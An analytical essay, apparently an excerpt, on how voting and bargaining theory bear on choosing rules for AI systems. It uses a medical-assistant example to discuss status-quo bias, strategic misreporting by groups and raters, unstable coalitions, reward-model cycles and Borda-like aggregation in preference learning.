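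Somebody must also decide whether to allow lotteries. Under Nash's formula, the toss between X and Y scores higher than any of the three rules alone. If lotteries over all three are allowed, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution could give every group about 63 per cent of its best possible gain, more than twice the smallest share under Z alone. Many people would object to choosing a medical rule by lottery, but excluding lotteries also changes the result.

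### Unanimity and the status quo

A bargaining formula never leaves anybody below the default, so it gives every party something like a veto. Critics have long argued that vetoes favour the existing arrangement.

Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, argued that a system in which everyone consents to every policy is "logically unattainable". A law can require, forbid or permit an act, and doing nothing is also a choice of policy. If G2 wants the medical assistant to answer without a clinician and G3 wants to ban this, having no rule means permitting it, and G3 must live under a policy it never accepted. In one of Rae's examples, unanimity would let him keep his twenty-seventh fur coat while somebody else's sick child went hungry.

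The philosopher Brian Barry had already argued in *Political Argument* (1965) that a group can use a veto offensively, by blocking a change it would welcome until it is paid to consent. Opponents of redistribution have objected too. The libertarian Murray Rothbard, in the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*, complained that Buchanan and Tullock's unanimity rule looks libertarian but in practice protects the status quo.

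Anthony McGann extended the criticism in 2004 to every rule that requires more than a simple majority. He argued that such a rule favours the status quo, and therefore favours the voters who like the status quo more. Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, quote him and give an example. Five people vote under a two-thirds rule, and the three who want to replace the status quo fall short. If all five swap preferences, three people want to keep the status quo, and it survives again. Under a neutral rule, reversing everyone's preferences would have reversed the outcome.

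The earlier example with two dimensions shows how much this can matter. If every group must consent to a change, a rule at the compromise of (15, 15) stays there, which protects the groups from the three votes that left them all worse off. But a rule at (10, 10), G1's ideal, would also stay in place. So would a rule at any other point in the triangle between the three ideals, however good or bad it is for any one group.

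Viktor Vanberg (2004), in *The Status Quo in Contractarian-Constitutionalist Perspective*, calls this objection one of the most common and persistent that contractarians face. Munger and Georg Vanberg reply that critics conflate two complaints. One is that the rule treats options unequally, because the status quo needs fewer supporters than its rivals do. The other is that it treats people unequally, because supporters of the status quo get too much power. Some inequality between options may be worth having, since stable rules make it easier for people to plan their lives.

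Their main reply is that anyone who calls the status quo unfair needs a standard of fairness that doesn't depend on agreement. Buchanan doubted that there was one. In a 1975 exchange that they quote, he asked "who are you and I to impose our private values". In Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013), the economist Peter Boettke adds that Buchanan gave the status quo no moral weight and saw it only as the place where any reform had to begin.

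Buchanan's partial answer to blocked changes was compensation, as in the factory smoke example, and he insisted that people actually pay it. If the default is warnings, G3 might persuade G2 to accept clinician sign-off by paying for enough clinicians to keep the wait short. This would sometimes work, but it would favour groups with money. Buchanan and Tullock also thought that people agree more easily on rules that will last a long time, because they are less sure how those rules will affect them. G2 might worry less about sign-off if its members thought they could one day be the patients whom a clinician saves from bad advice.

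The reply defends agreement better than it defends any particular default. Viktor Vanberg explains in *Political Economy with a Normative Purpose* (2026) that Buchanan judged institutions by whether the people living under them voluntarily agreed to them. Only the developer agreed to its current policy, so by this standard the policy has no special authority. Existing law may have a better claim, particularly if people have relied on it for years. But Buchanan conceded in *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty*, that his account of how people contract into a social order strictly applies only to a community whose members live forever. Real people inherit arrangements made before they were born, and most of an AI company's users would have had no more say in its existing policy, even if that policy is only a few months old.

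Voting can also favour the status quo, as it does in parliaments that always include the status quo in the final vote. But voters can choose a procedure that treats every option alike. Bargaining theory has no such procedure, because gains can't be measured until somebody has chosen a default outcome to measure them from.

### Whether open axioms answer the charge

A supporter of bargaining can grant all of this and still deny that the results are arbitrary in a damaging way. The axioms are public, so people can argue about them before they know who will benefit. Somebody who objects to Y can say exactly what she rejects. She might reject Nash's formula because it ignores losing options, or accept the formula and dispute the default. This is much better than having a developer weigh people's interests privately and announce a result.

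This is a good reason to prefer an open formula to a hidden judgement, but it doesn't favour bargaining over voting, because voting theory also has axioms, including Arrow's. Munger and Vanberg describe Kenneth May's theorem that, with two options, simple majority voting is the only method that treats voters equally, treats options equally, and lets one extra supporter break a tie. *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation* covers axioms for methods that give each option a score. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences (2017)* starts from Arrow's axioms, without requiring transitivity, and derives a kind of utilitarianism that follows the majority whenever people compare two plain options.

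A defender of the Borda count can publish its axioms and invite objections just as easily as a defender of the Nash bargaining solution can. Riker could reply to both that if several reasonable sets of axioms lead to different rules for the medical assistant, being open about the choice doesn't make any one of those rules the right one.

Bargaining also requires people to trust more inputs than voting does. Anybody can recount ballots, but it's much harder to check whether warnings are worth 6 to G1, or what G3 would have if talks failed. A regulator could partly address this by running the calculation under every plausible default and publishing all the results. If the results were all the same, the charge of arbitrariness would be much weaker. For the medical assistant, however, the three candidate defaults lead to three different outcomes.

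## Whether bargaining escapes misreporting and unstable coalitions

Even if everyone agreed on a formula and a default, a regulator would still need to know the groups' utilities, and would usually have to ask them. The groups could then lie, as Riker said voters do. Riker also said that majorities cycle. Similarly, two groups that dislike a bargain might try to replace it, as they would the winner of a vote.

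### A lie that keeps the true ranking

G1's true gains from refusal (X), warnings (Y) and clinician sign-off (Z) are 10, 6 and 3. Suppose G1 reports 10, 3 and 1, while the other groups report honestly and the default is still worth 0 to everyone.

| Rule | G1's report | G2 | G3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 | 6 | 60 |
| Y | 3 | 8 | 2 | 48 |
| Z | 1 | 4 | 7 | 28 |

G1's lie moves the Nash solution from Y to X, which raises G1's true gain from 6 to 10 and lowers G2's from 8 to 1. The same lie moves the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution from Z to Y, which raises G1's true gain from 3 to 6. The lie doesn't change G1's ranking of the options, so G1 couldn't have told it on a ballot that recorded only order.

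The lie is also safe under the Nash formula. G1 has exaggerated how much better X is than Y, and how much better Y is than Z. Because the formula multiplies gains, the result will either stay the same or move to a rule G1 prefers, whatever the other groups report. Dowding and van Hees pointed out that manipulating a vote successfully generally requires knowing other people's preferences, but G1 needs no information about the other groups, at least when the list of rules is fixed and there are no lotteries.

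The other groups can do the same. If all three halve their reported gains from everything except their favourite, the products for X, Y and Z become 15, 24 and 21, so Y wins again. But if G3 then cuts those reports to a quarter of its true gains, Z wins with 21, against 12 for Y and 7.5 for X. The group that exaggerates most has an advantage, and the exaggeration has no obvious stopping point. If each group claimed to prefer no agreement to either of the other groups' favourites, no rule would be acceptable to all three. The developer would then release the assistant with no rule, the outcome they all like least.

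A regulator could stop the exaggeration by making every group report 10 for its favourite, 3 for its second choice and 1 for its last. All three products would then be 30, so the formula could not choose between the options any better than the rankings could.

### Dividing something between two people

Lying does less damage in the case economists have studied most, where two people divide a single good. In an example from *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs 2008), the EU and a country that wants to join negotiate the tariff the country will charge on European goods. The tariff can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the country wants it high. If both sides are risk-neutral, the Nash solution is 0.5. If the country is risk-averse, with a utility of √*t* from a tariff of *t*, the solution is only 0.33, because a small tariff already gives the country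 much of the utility it could get. The country therefore does better by pretending to be risk-neutral, and so does the EU.

Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian proved a general version of this in 1979. Gómez (2003) explains in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* that they assumed two risk-averse people dividing one good under the Nash solution, with neither allowed to report a liking for risk. Each person then does best by reporting the least risk aversion allowed, whatever the other person does, and they end up with half each. An equal split is reasonable, but it no longer depends on anything about the two people, so an arbitrator could have chosen it without using the Nash formula.

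With several goods, people may also lie about which goods they prefer, and no single lie is always best. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, showed that for a class of solutions including Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's, two people who both lie can still reach an attractive result, in which each gets what they would have bought at market prices if both had started with equal incomes. This is one possible equilibrium, meaning that neither person would want to change their report alone.

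A rule for AI applies to everybody, so it is more like a public good. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, extended Sobel's approach to cover public goods and larger groups, and found similarly attractive equilibria under some conditions. But lying can also produce an outcome that could be improved for some people without hurting others. In his model, people choose how much of the good to produce and who pays for it, whereas the medical groups have three fixed rules and no way to pay each other.

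Crawford and Varian's result also depends on the limit on reports. Suppose one person is neutral about risk and the other has the square-root utility from the tariff example. Honest reports would give the first person two thirds of the good, and lies within the limit would give each of them half. Gómez removes the limit and finds that the first person could then get anything from half to three quarters. If she can commit to her report before the other person chooses his, she can get three quarters.

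### The price of guaranteed honesty

Aanund Hylland looked for methods under which nobody could ever gain by misstating their utilities. He wrote up the answer in 1980 but never published it. *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives a simpler proof, which assumes that there are at least three options and that people care about their expected utility. People may report any utilities with a single favourite. The method may use chance, but if everyone has the same favourite, it must choose that option.

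The only methods that meet these conditions and never reward lying are random dictatorships, which give each person a fixed probability of having their favourite adopted. Drawing one ballot at random, which Dowding mentioned, is the version that gives everyone an equal chance. If the method may not use chance, the same person's favourite must always be adopted, which makes that person an ordinary dictator.

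Random dictatorship is very bad at compromise. Suppose the regulator adds a fourth rule to the medical list, worth 8 to G1, 7 to G2 and 6.5 to G3. Every group ranks it second, and the product of its values is 364, far above Y's 96, but a random dictatorship would never choose it. Dutta and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which 1,000 people have 1,000 different favourites but all rank the same option second.

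If people's utilities for two options are always either equal or at least some minimum distance apart, there are methods other than random dictatorship that give no incentive to lie. However, Dutta and colleagues show that these methods approach random dictatorship as the minimum shrinks. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that when people can have several joint favourites, no extension of random dictatorship is both efficient and free of incentives to lie.

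The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers methods that use rankings without chance. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes That Mix Voting with Chance*, extended the analysis to rankings with chance, and Hylland extended it to utilities. People can therefore sometimes gain by lying under any voting or bargaining method that most people would want to use, so a bargaining formula is no worse than a vote in this respect.

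How often lying helps the liar is a separate question, as it was for voting. A defender of bargaining would need evidence that manipulation is rare, like Mackie's for voting. That evidence would probably be harder to find for bargaining, because G1 needed no special knowledge to benefit from its lie.

### Bargaining with private information

Hylland required honesty to be the best policy whatever other people did, but Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, required only that it be best on average when the other side is honest. They studied a seller and a buyer of a single object. Each knows their own value for the object but not the other's, the two values are independent, and the ranges of possible values overlap and have no gaps. Both are risk-neutral, and either can refuse to take part. Under these assumptions, no method can ensure that the object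 changes hands whenever the buyer values it more, unless an outsider contributes money.

Suppose a seller and a buyer each value an object at somewhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Each names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. A seller who values the object at 0.50 does best to ask for about 0.58, and a buyer who values it at 0.70 does best to offer 0.55. They don't trade, although both would have gained at a price of 0.60.

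In this game the buyer and seller trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other method under their assumptions gives higher total gains on average. The pair miss about 44 per cent of the worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable, so they lose only about 16 per cent of the possible gains.

The theorem has exceptions. Myerson and Satterthwaite point out that if the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's can only be 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 leads to trade exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that efficient trade can be possible if people value the object more as they get richer. A later version of the paper notes that the losses tend to disappear in markets with many buyers and sellers.

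The theorem is about a buyer and a seller, not three groups choosing a medical rule. It still matters for the contractarian case, because bargaining was supposed to offer both an efficient outcome and a guarantee that nobody does worse than the default. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already found methods that produce honest reports and efficient outcomes without outside money, but these can leave some people expecting to lose. When people have private information, a bargain may therefore have to give up either some of the gains or the guarantee, which majority voting does not offer.

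### Whether anyone could check the numbers

Officials can't see dishonesty on a ballot either, but rankings are easier to compare with what people say and do. If G1 had spent years campaigning for warnings over clinician sign-off, a ballot that ranked sign-off higher would look odd, but its report of 3 for warnings would not, because it still puts warnings above sign-off.

If G1 values refusal (X) at 10 and no rule (the default) at 0, a gain of 6 from warnings means that G1 is indifferent between having warnings for certain and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of refusal and a 40 per cent chance of no rule. By reporting 3, G1 claims that a 30 per cent chance of refusal would be enough. A regulator could ask G1 about such gambles, but G1 could lie about those too unless the gamble were real. A real gamble could leave a medical assistant unregulated, and few regulators would risk that to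 check whether G1 was telling the truth.

Inferring utilities from behaviour instead might help the regulator somewhat, because behaviour is usually harder to fake than a reported number. If G1's members happily used a rival assistant that gave warnings, it would be hard for them to claim that warnings are nearly worthless. But if they knew the regulator was inferring their utilities this way, they might boycott the rival for a few months. What someone uses is also weak evidence of what rule she wants for everybody else.

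A developer could also train a model of each person and take the utilities from it. People could then no longer lie directly, though they might still try to influence the model's training data. But the model would have to be very accurate. If it underestimated G1's gain from warnings by slightly more than an eighth, the Nash solution would move from Y to Z. The developer could also misreport everyone's utilities at once, and they might never find out.

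### Why a bargain holds together

When three parties divide 100 by majority vote, as in the earlier example, even an almost equal split is unstable.

| Division | A | B | C | Who prefers it to the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 34 | 33 | 33 | – |
| B and C cut out A | 0 | 50 | 50 | B and C |
| A makes C a better offer | 40 | 0 | 60 | A and C |
| B makes A a better offer | 50 | 50 | 0 | A and B |

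C now has nothing and can start another round. No division would end the process, because every pair would already need to hold the whole 100 between them. Any pair with less could take the rest from the third party. Adding up the three pairs gives 300 and counts each party twice, so the parties would need 150 in total, and only 100 is available.

The core is the set of outcomes that no group with the power to act on its own would overturn. It is empty here, and it is also empty in a majority cycle if any majority can act.

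Bargaining theory avoids this because, as Kıbrıs points out, an agreement in the standard model needs everyone's consent, and anyone can force the default by refusing. Once the groups have agreed on Y, G2 can block a switch to X, even though G1 and G3 would both gain from it.

The unanimity requirement, not the Nash formula, stops coalitions from overturning the result. If the regulator used the formula to choose Y but let any majority replace it, the original cycle would return. If the regulator instead held an ordinary vote but gave each group a veto over any later change, whichever rule won would stay, because moving from any of the three rules to another hurts some group. Voters can adopt a unanimity requirement as easily as bargainers can, but it would have the same drawback, since vetoes favour whatever is already in place.

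The veto must also cover everything the parties could do outside the negotiation. If G1 and G3 can persuade a legislature to overrule the bargain by majority vote, they can end it whenever they choose.

### Who makes the first offer

Real bargaining bodies often decide by majority, and many of them reach decisions. David Baron and John Ferejohn's *Bargaining in Legislatures* (1989) explains how, using a model of a legislature with explicit rules about who may propose and how members vote. These rules can make the result predictable where a theory without institutions gives no prediction.

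In the simplest version, the legislature picks a member at random to propose a division, and everyone votes on it immediately. If it fails, the legislature picks a proposer again. With three equally likely proposers and no penalty for waiting, each member expects about 33 out of 100 from starting again. The proposer therefore offers 33 to one other member, keeps 67, and gives the third nothing, and the division passes two votes to one.

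Before the legislature picks a proposer, everyone has the same prospects. But one random draw then decides who gets two thirds and who gets nothing, which would have done little to reassure Riker. If everyone had to agree to the division, the proposer would have to offer each of the others a third and would keep only about a third.

Small procedural changes can greatly affect the outcome of bargaining. Ali, Bernheim and Fan (2018), in *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining*, show that the first proposer takes everything if members can rule out enough of the possible next proposers one round ahead. Members who know they won't propose next expect nothing from the next round, so the first proposer can win their votes without offering them a share. Publishing the order of proposers in advance, even for the sake of openness, could have this effect. Allowing amendments doesn't reliably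 make bargaining fairer either. Britz and Gersbach (2026), in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, find that it leads to longer delays and less equal shares than Baron and Ferejohn had predicted.

People bargain less ruthlessly than the model predicts. Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, had groups of five divide $25, which shrank by a fifth after each failed round. When amendments were not allowed, the theory predicted that the proposer would keep $17. In the divisions that passed, proposers kept $8.30 on average, and the next-largest share averaged $6.62. When amendments were allowed, the averages were $6.21 and $5.47. In the last five elections without amendments, however, about two thirds of proposals gave two people $2 or less between them.

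Coalition governments also seem to share power more evenly than the model predicts. *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining* describes evidence that parties receive cabinet posts roughly in proportion to the votes they contribute, without the large bonus expected for the prime minister's party. So proposal power is real, but probably smaller than in the model.

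### Trading votes

Legislators also bargain by promising to support each other's bills. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020) quotes Tullock's claim that where such vote trading is normal, "the problem of the cyclical majority vanishes". Legislators would give up votes on matters they cared little about and gain votes on matters they cared about a lot, so the result would reflect how strongly they felt.

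Riker and Steven Brams published a counterexample in 1973. Three legislators vote on six bills, and all six would pass without trading. In each trade, two legislators swap votes to defeat two bills.

| | Legislator 1 | Legislator 2 | Legislator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trades | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After 2 and 3 trade | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| After 1 and 2 trade | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| After 1 and 3 trade | 0 | 0 | 0 |

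Each trade helps the two legislators who make it but harms the third by more than they gain. After all the trades, all three are worse off than when they began.

If people's opinions on one bill don't depend on what happens to the others, trading votes can't lead to a Condorcet winner that honest voting would have missed. Casella and Macé credit this argument to the economist R. E. Park. If a bill is decided against the majority, most people would prefer the result with that one decision reversed. The only possible Condorcet winner is therefore the result in which the majority gets its way on every bill, which is what honest voting without trades produces.

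Casella and Palfrey (2018) are more hopeful about stability. In *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory*, they proved that some sequence of trades always leads to a point where nobody wants to trade again. Legislators will eventually reach such a point if trades happen at random and any profitable trade might come next, but some ways of choosing the next trade may still lead to endless cycles. *Trading Votes for Votes* (Casella and Palfrey, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which people's trades did move towards stability.

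Stability in their sense is a weak condition. If one legislator acquired most of the votes on every bill, the result would count as stable because nobody could gain from further trades. Even this weak stability is lost when legislators can sell their votes for money, because Casella and Macé note that a market for votes has an empty core.

### What binding agreements and mediators can do

A defender of bargaining can answer that if all three groups sign a contract to accept the result, G1 and G3 can't reopen it later. That would work if somebody enforced it, but the groups could just as well sign a contract to accept the result of a vote. The contract must also bind everyone. In Casella and Palfrey's model, each trade is final because legislators physically hand over their ballots, but they can still make new trades that undo the effects of old ones.

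Bargaining between AI systems might make better commitments possible. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton consider agents that can verify one another's commitments, for example by reading source code. Each agent can commit to a strategy that responds to the others' strategies. Under mild assumptions about the agents' beliefs, each has a reason to choose strategies that guarantee every agent at least as much as it would get from its least favourite efficient outcome.

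In the medical example this would guarantee G1 a gain of 3, G2 a gain of 1 and G3 a gain of 2. That would rule out the outcome in which everyone exaggerates and the developer releases the assistant with no rule. But it guarantees no group more than it would gain from its least favourite of the three rules. The result also assumes that the agents already know one another's utilities, though Macé and colleagues expect they can extend it to private information by having agents conditionally disclose what they know.

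A mediator could take confidential reports and compute the solution, but the losses from bluffing would remain. Myerson and Satterthwaite explain that for any bargaining game, a mediator can ask for the parties' true values, work out how they would have bluffed, and apply the result of those bluffs. Nobody then gains by lying, because the mediator has already bluffed on their behalf. In the example of the seller and buyer, an honest mediator would have to refuse every trade in which the buyer's value exceeded the seller's by less than 0.25, even though both had reported values showing they would gain from it.

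Another approach is to limit what a liar can gain. When there are two parties and lotteries are allowed, the Nash solution gives each party at least half of the highest utility it reported, which Gómez sees as some protection against the other side's lies. The medical example has no lotteries, and G1's lie left an honest G2 with a gain of 1 instead of the 8 it could have had.

Fixing the terms in advance is a simpler protection. If the price is set at 0.50 and the seller and buyer trade only when both accept, neither can gain by lying, because nothing they say affects the price. They would capture 75 per cent of the possible gains, compared with 84 per cent in the bidding game. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee 2007) shows more generally that a fixed price can keep at least half of the gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

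Limiting votes can also discourage lying. Casella and Macé find the most promising results for schemes that give each voter a fixed stock of votes to spread over several decisions. If G1 used most of its votes on the medical assistant, it would have few left for the next rule, so exaggerating would reduce its influence there. Such schemes would let people show how much they care, which was one of the main attractions of bargaining, but they are a form of voting.

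## Evidence on preferences over AI behaviour and AI rules

Mackie's evidence that cycles are rare and manipulation is limited comes from elections and legislatures. AI developers make two kinds of choice that may not resemble either. They choose a model's response to a particular question from an almost unlimited number of possible responses. They also choose among a few rules to govern all its responses. For the medical assistant, for example, the rules are refusal (X), warnings (Y) and clinician sign-off (Z). Most of the available data is about the first kind of choice.

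### Reward models and cycles

Developers commonly show people pairs of responses and ask which is better. They use the answers to fit a reward model, which gives every response a single score, and then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback.

A reward model gives each response a single score, and a ranking by scores never contains a cycle, so no reward model can represent the cyclic majority preferences of the three medical groups. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no ties, a reward model can agree with the majority about every pair of responses if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

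They also estimate how likely cycles are. With three responses, about 6 per cent of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings produce one. With *n* responses and at least three people, the chance of a cycle is at least

1 − *c*₁e^(−*c*₂*n*)

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are positive constants, so it approaches certainty quickly as the list grows. This holds under the impartial culture, in which every ranking is equally likely. It also holds under a less restrictive assumption called the Luce model. Each response then has a weight, and people fill in their rankings from the top, picking each response with a probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay between two fixed limits.

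Condorcet winners also become rare as the number of responses, *n*, grows. With three people, the chance that one exists falls roughly in line with 1/√*n*, so quadrupling the number of responses roughly halves it. With a larger panel, the chance still falls towards zero even if slightly under half of the members have preferences that don't follow the model.

These results keep the number of people fixed while the list of responses grows, which makes them less damaging to voting than they seem. Under the Luce model, any one person has a two-thirds chance of preferring a response with weight 2 to one with weight 1. A majority of a panel of three will prefer the lower-weight response 26 per cent of the time, but a majority of a panel of 101 will do so less than once in a thousand. In a very large population, majorities would follow the weights, so there would be no cycle if no two weights were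 equal.

The cycles in the Luce model therefore come mostly from asking too few people. They are a problem for a developer who has only a handful of ratings per response, but they are weak evidence of what the public would prefer. The model doesn't rule out cycles in the public's preferences either, since it assumes that everyone draws rankings from the same distribution, and the three medical groups clearly don't.

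### Looking for cycles in real feedback

Liu and colleagues checked their rates with simulations. Several other studies find cycles in preference data, but not the majority cycles that worried Riker. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) counts cases in which a LLaMA3 model, acting as a judge, prefers A to B and B to C but not A to C. These cases show inconsistency in a single judge, whereas a majority cycle can arise even when each person's preferences are consistent.

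*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) constructs preference cycles by choosing three responses that each beat another on a different quality, such as honesty or helpfulness. A person who changed criteria between comparisons could produce the same pattern. The experiment tests whether models can learn cycles, so it offers no evidence about how common they are.

*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) removed cycles from preference data and got better results at choosing responses, ranking models and training them to follow instructions. It concludes that most of the cycles were noise. That is probably right, although a method that deletes genuine disagreement might also score better on a benchmark designed around one correct ranking.

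None of these papers measures how often majorities cycle when people compare AI responses, which is the number that Riker's argument needs.

Some evidence suggests that a cycle would often do little harm. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) looked at 107 prompts with three annotators each. For 79.4 per cent of the prompts, at least two of the three annotators accepted more than one response, and only one prompt had no response that at least two accepted. Two out of three is a low threshold, but if most people accept several responses, it matters less which of them the model gives.

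### A lottery that no response beats

Voting theory has its own method for handling cycles, the maximal lottery. It assigns each response a probability so that no single response or other lottery beats it on average in majority comparisons.

In the original medical example, each option gets a probability of one third. When the majorities are uneven, so are the probabilities. For example, the 100 people who judged which medical rule would do the least harm put X above Y by 75 to 25, Y above Z by 65 to 35, and Z above X by 60 to 40, giving margins of 50, 30 and 20 points. Each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so X gets 30 per cent, Y 20 per cent and Z 50 per cent. Against a model that always chose X, the lottery would lose by 50 points a fifth of the time, when it drew Y, and win by 20 points half the time, when it drew Z, so its average margin would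 be zero.

Developers can approximate such a lottery by making two versions of a model compete to write the response people prefer. The method is called Nash learning from human feedback, after Nash's work on equilibrium in games. It is unrelated to his bargaining solution and needs no default outcome or utilities.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey a result that favours the lottery. Suppose people's utilities run from 0 to 1, and people choose the better response more reliably when the difference in utility is larger. The lottery's guarantee on total utility is then close to the best possible for any method that uses only anonymous comparisons. When people's choices are very reliable, the worst-case shortfall, measured as a ratio, is at least about twice as large under standard reward learning as under the lottery.

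A lottery suits individual responses better than rules. A model answers similar questions many times, so each group would see some responses it likes. However, two patients might ask the same question and one get an answer while the other gets a refusal. A regulator writing a single medical rule would draw only once, and some group might then live for years with the rule it likes least.

Liu and colleagues present the lottery as a way to preserve minority preferences, but they prove that it always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. Suppose option X is for the model to refuse. If 60 people rank the options X, Y, Z and 40 rank them Z, Y, X, the model refuses every time. The best argument for bargaining was that it would take account of minorities like these 40 people, and the lottery does not help them.

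### Why reward learning ranks responses as the Borda count does

In the usual reward model, the chance that people prefer one response to another depends on the difference between the two responses' scores. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and a separate score for each response, fitting this model gives the same ranking as the Borda count, which here ranks each response by the chance that a random person prefers it to a random alternative.

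1. The fitting process adjusts each score until the response's predicted average win rate matches its actual one.
2. Every response faces the same pool of alternatives, so a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate.
3. A response with a higher actual win rate must therefore end up with a higher score.

Suppose A, B and C in the earlier 100-voter election were three responses. C wins 56.5 per cent of its comparisons, B wins 51 per cent and A wins 42.5 per cent. Reward learning would put C first, although a majority prefers B to either A or C.

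Halpern and colleagues note that many developers first replace the split of opinion on each pair of responses with the majority's verdict. The ranking then depends on how many pairwise contests a response wins, so B comes first. Riker complained that the same preferences could produce different winners under different counting methods. Here developers choose the counting method when they clean the data, and few people outside the company would know that they had made a choice.

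Another problem arises because real reward models can't set each response's score independently. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat each written principle, such as being helpful or avoiding toxicity, as a voter. They show that a response can be less helpful and more toxic than another and still get a higher reward. This can happen with polynomial reward functions of any fixed degree and with some simple neural networks. The same parameters have to fit all the comparisons, so fitting larger or more frequent ones can make the model get a small, unanimous one wrong.

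The Borda count itself would never produce that error, but switching to a bargaining formula might not prevent it. Nash's efficiency axiom applies to the outcome the formula picks, and engineers would still have to train a model to follow that outcome.

### Near-duplicate responses

Reward learning has the same weakness that let the caterer change the winning drink by lengthening the list. The result can change without anyone intending it, because a language model may fill the pool of responses with slightly different versions of one answer.

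Suppose the 100 people who produced the majorities of 75, 65 and 60 are comparing responses, and the model generates three versions of Z with slightly different wording. People are evenly split between the versions.

| Versions of Z | Average win rate of X | Average win rate of Y | Average win rate of each Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5% | 45% | 47.5% |
| 3 | 48.75% | 55% | 48.75% |

The winner changes from X to Y although nobody's opinion has changed. Y does well against Z, so it benefits from facing Z more often.

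Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others in the pool. The three versions of Z would then together count for about as much as one. But somebody has to decide how to measure similarity, and two responses that look alike to an engineer may differ in a way that matters to a patient.

Extra losing options don't affect the Nash solution, which is a point in its favour. Exact copies of an option don't affect a maximal lottery either, though near copies can.

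### Strategic feedback

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) gives an example of how people might manipulate ratings. An evaluator thinks a response deserves a 3, but the average rating is going to be 5. She can pull the average down to 4 by giving a lower rating than she believes in. For instance, if the other two ratings were both 6, she could do this by giving a 0 instead of a 3. If the developer used the median, she could not gain by lying, because the median would be 6 either way.

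*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that two methods designed for people with diverse preferences can reward lying. Under one of them, a single strategic rater can in the worst case reduce the trained model's benefit almost to zero, even though a very good model was possible.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, identify methods under which people never gain by lying about their preferences. One is random dictatorship. Another has people vote separately on each question the model will face, choosing between two possible responses. Exaggerating doesn't help under this second method because only the direction of a vote counts.

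This second method is possible despite Hylland's theorem because Wojtowicz and colleagues assume more about people's preferences, namely that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of the responses and that benefits add up across questions. Their method also leaves out how strongly people feel about each question, which is the information bargaining was supposed to use.

These papers don't measure how often raters lie. A paid rater who will never use the medical assistant has little reason to lie, but a patients' group or doctors' association has much more if it knows its answers will decide a medical rule. Honest feedback on responses would therefore be weak evidence that people would be honest about rules.

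Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, points out that whoever designs the process can manipulate it more directly, because designers decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them. They could include only their allies, for example, or ask loaded questions. They can't make these decisions by consulting society's combined values, because the combined values depend on the decisions. Baum's evidence comes largely from human politics, such as voter suppression and gerrymandering, but the argument applies to bargaining too. Somebody has to decide whether patients without a doctor are a party to the bargain, and how to measure what they would gain.

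### Why comparisons are not enough for a bargain

A developer could not always replace reward learning with bargaining by running a new formula on the same data. Halpern and colleagues give an example in which one response is worth 2 to everybody and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, but the first response has the higher product (4 against 3, taking one person from each half).

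If everyone chooses the response that is worth more to them, the comparisons split evenly. They would also split evenly if half the people barely preferred one response and half barely preferred the other. With one comparison from each person, nobody can tell these cases apart, or tell whether, and how strongly, the product favours the first response.

The problem may be fairly easy to reduce. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough, under some assumptions about how preferences depend on features of the responses. The time people take to choose may also indicate how much they care. But both methods estimate utilities, and the bargain would still need a default.

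### The veto core

Dong and colleagues give three grounds for withholding consent. Two of them, lack of support and the presence of a decisively better option, are familiar from voting. The third, protection of minorities, is closest to what bargaining offers.

Their basic version, the veto core, gives everyone equal power to block options. A group can block an option if all its members prefer certain other options to it, and the group's share of the population plus those options' share of all the options is more than 100%.

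In the earlier example, 60 people rank the medical rules X, Y, Z and 40 rank them Z, Y, X. Suppose everyone accepts their top two.

| Rule | Who rejects it | Their share of the population | Share they must exceed | Blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | The 40 | 40% | 33% | Yes |
| Y | Nobody | – | – | No |
| Z | The 60 | 60% | 33% | Yes |

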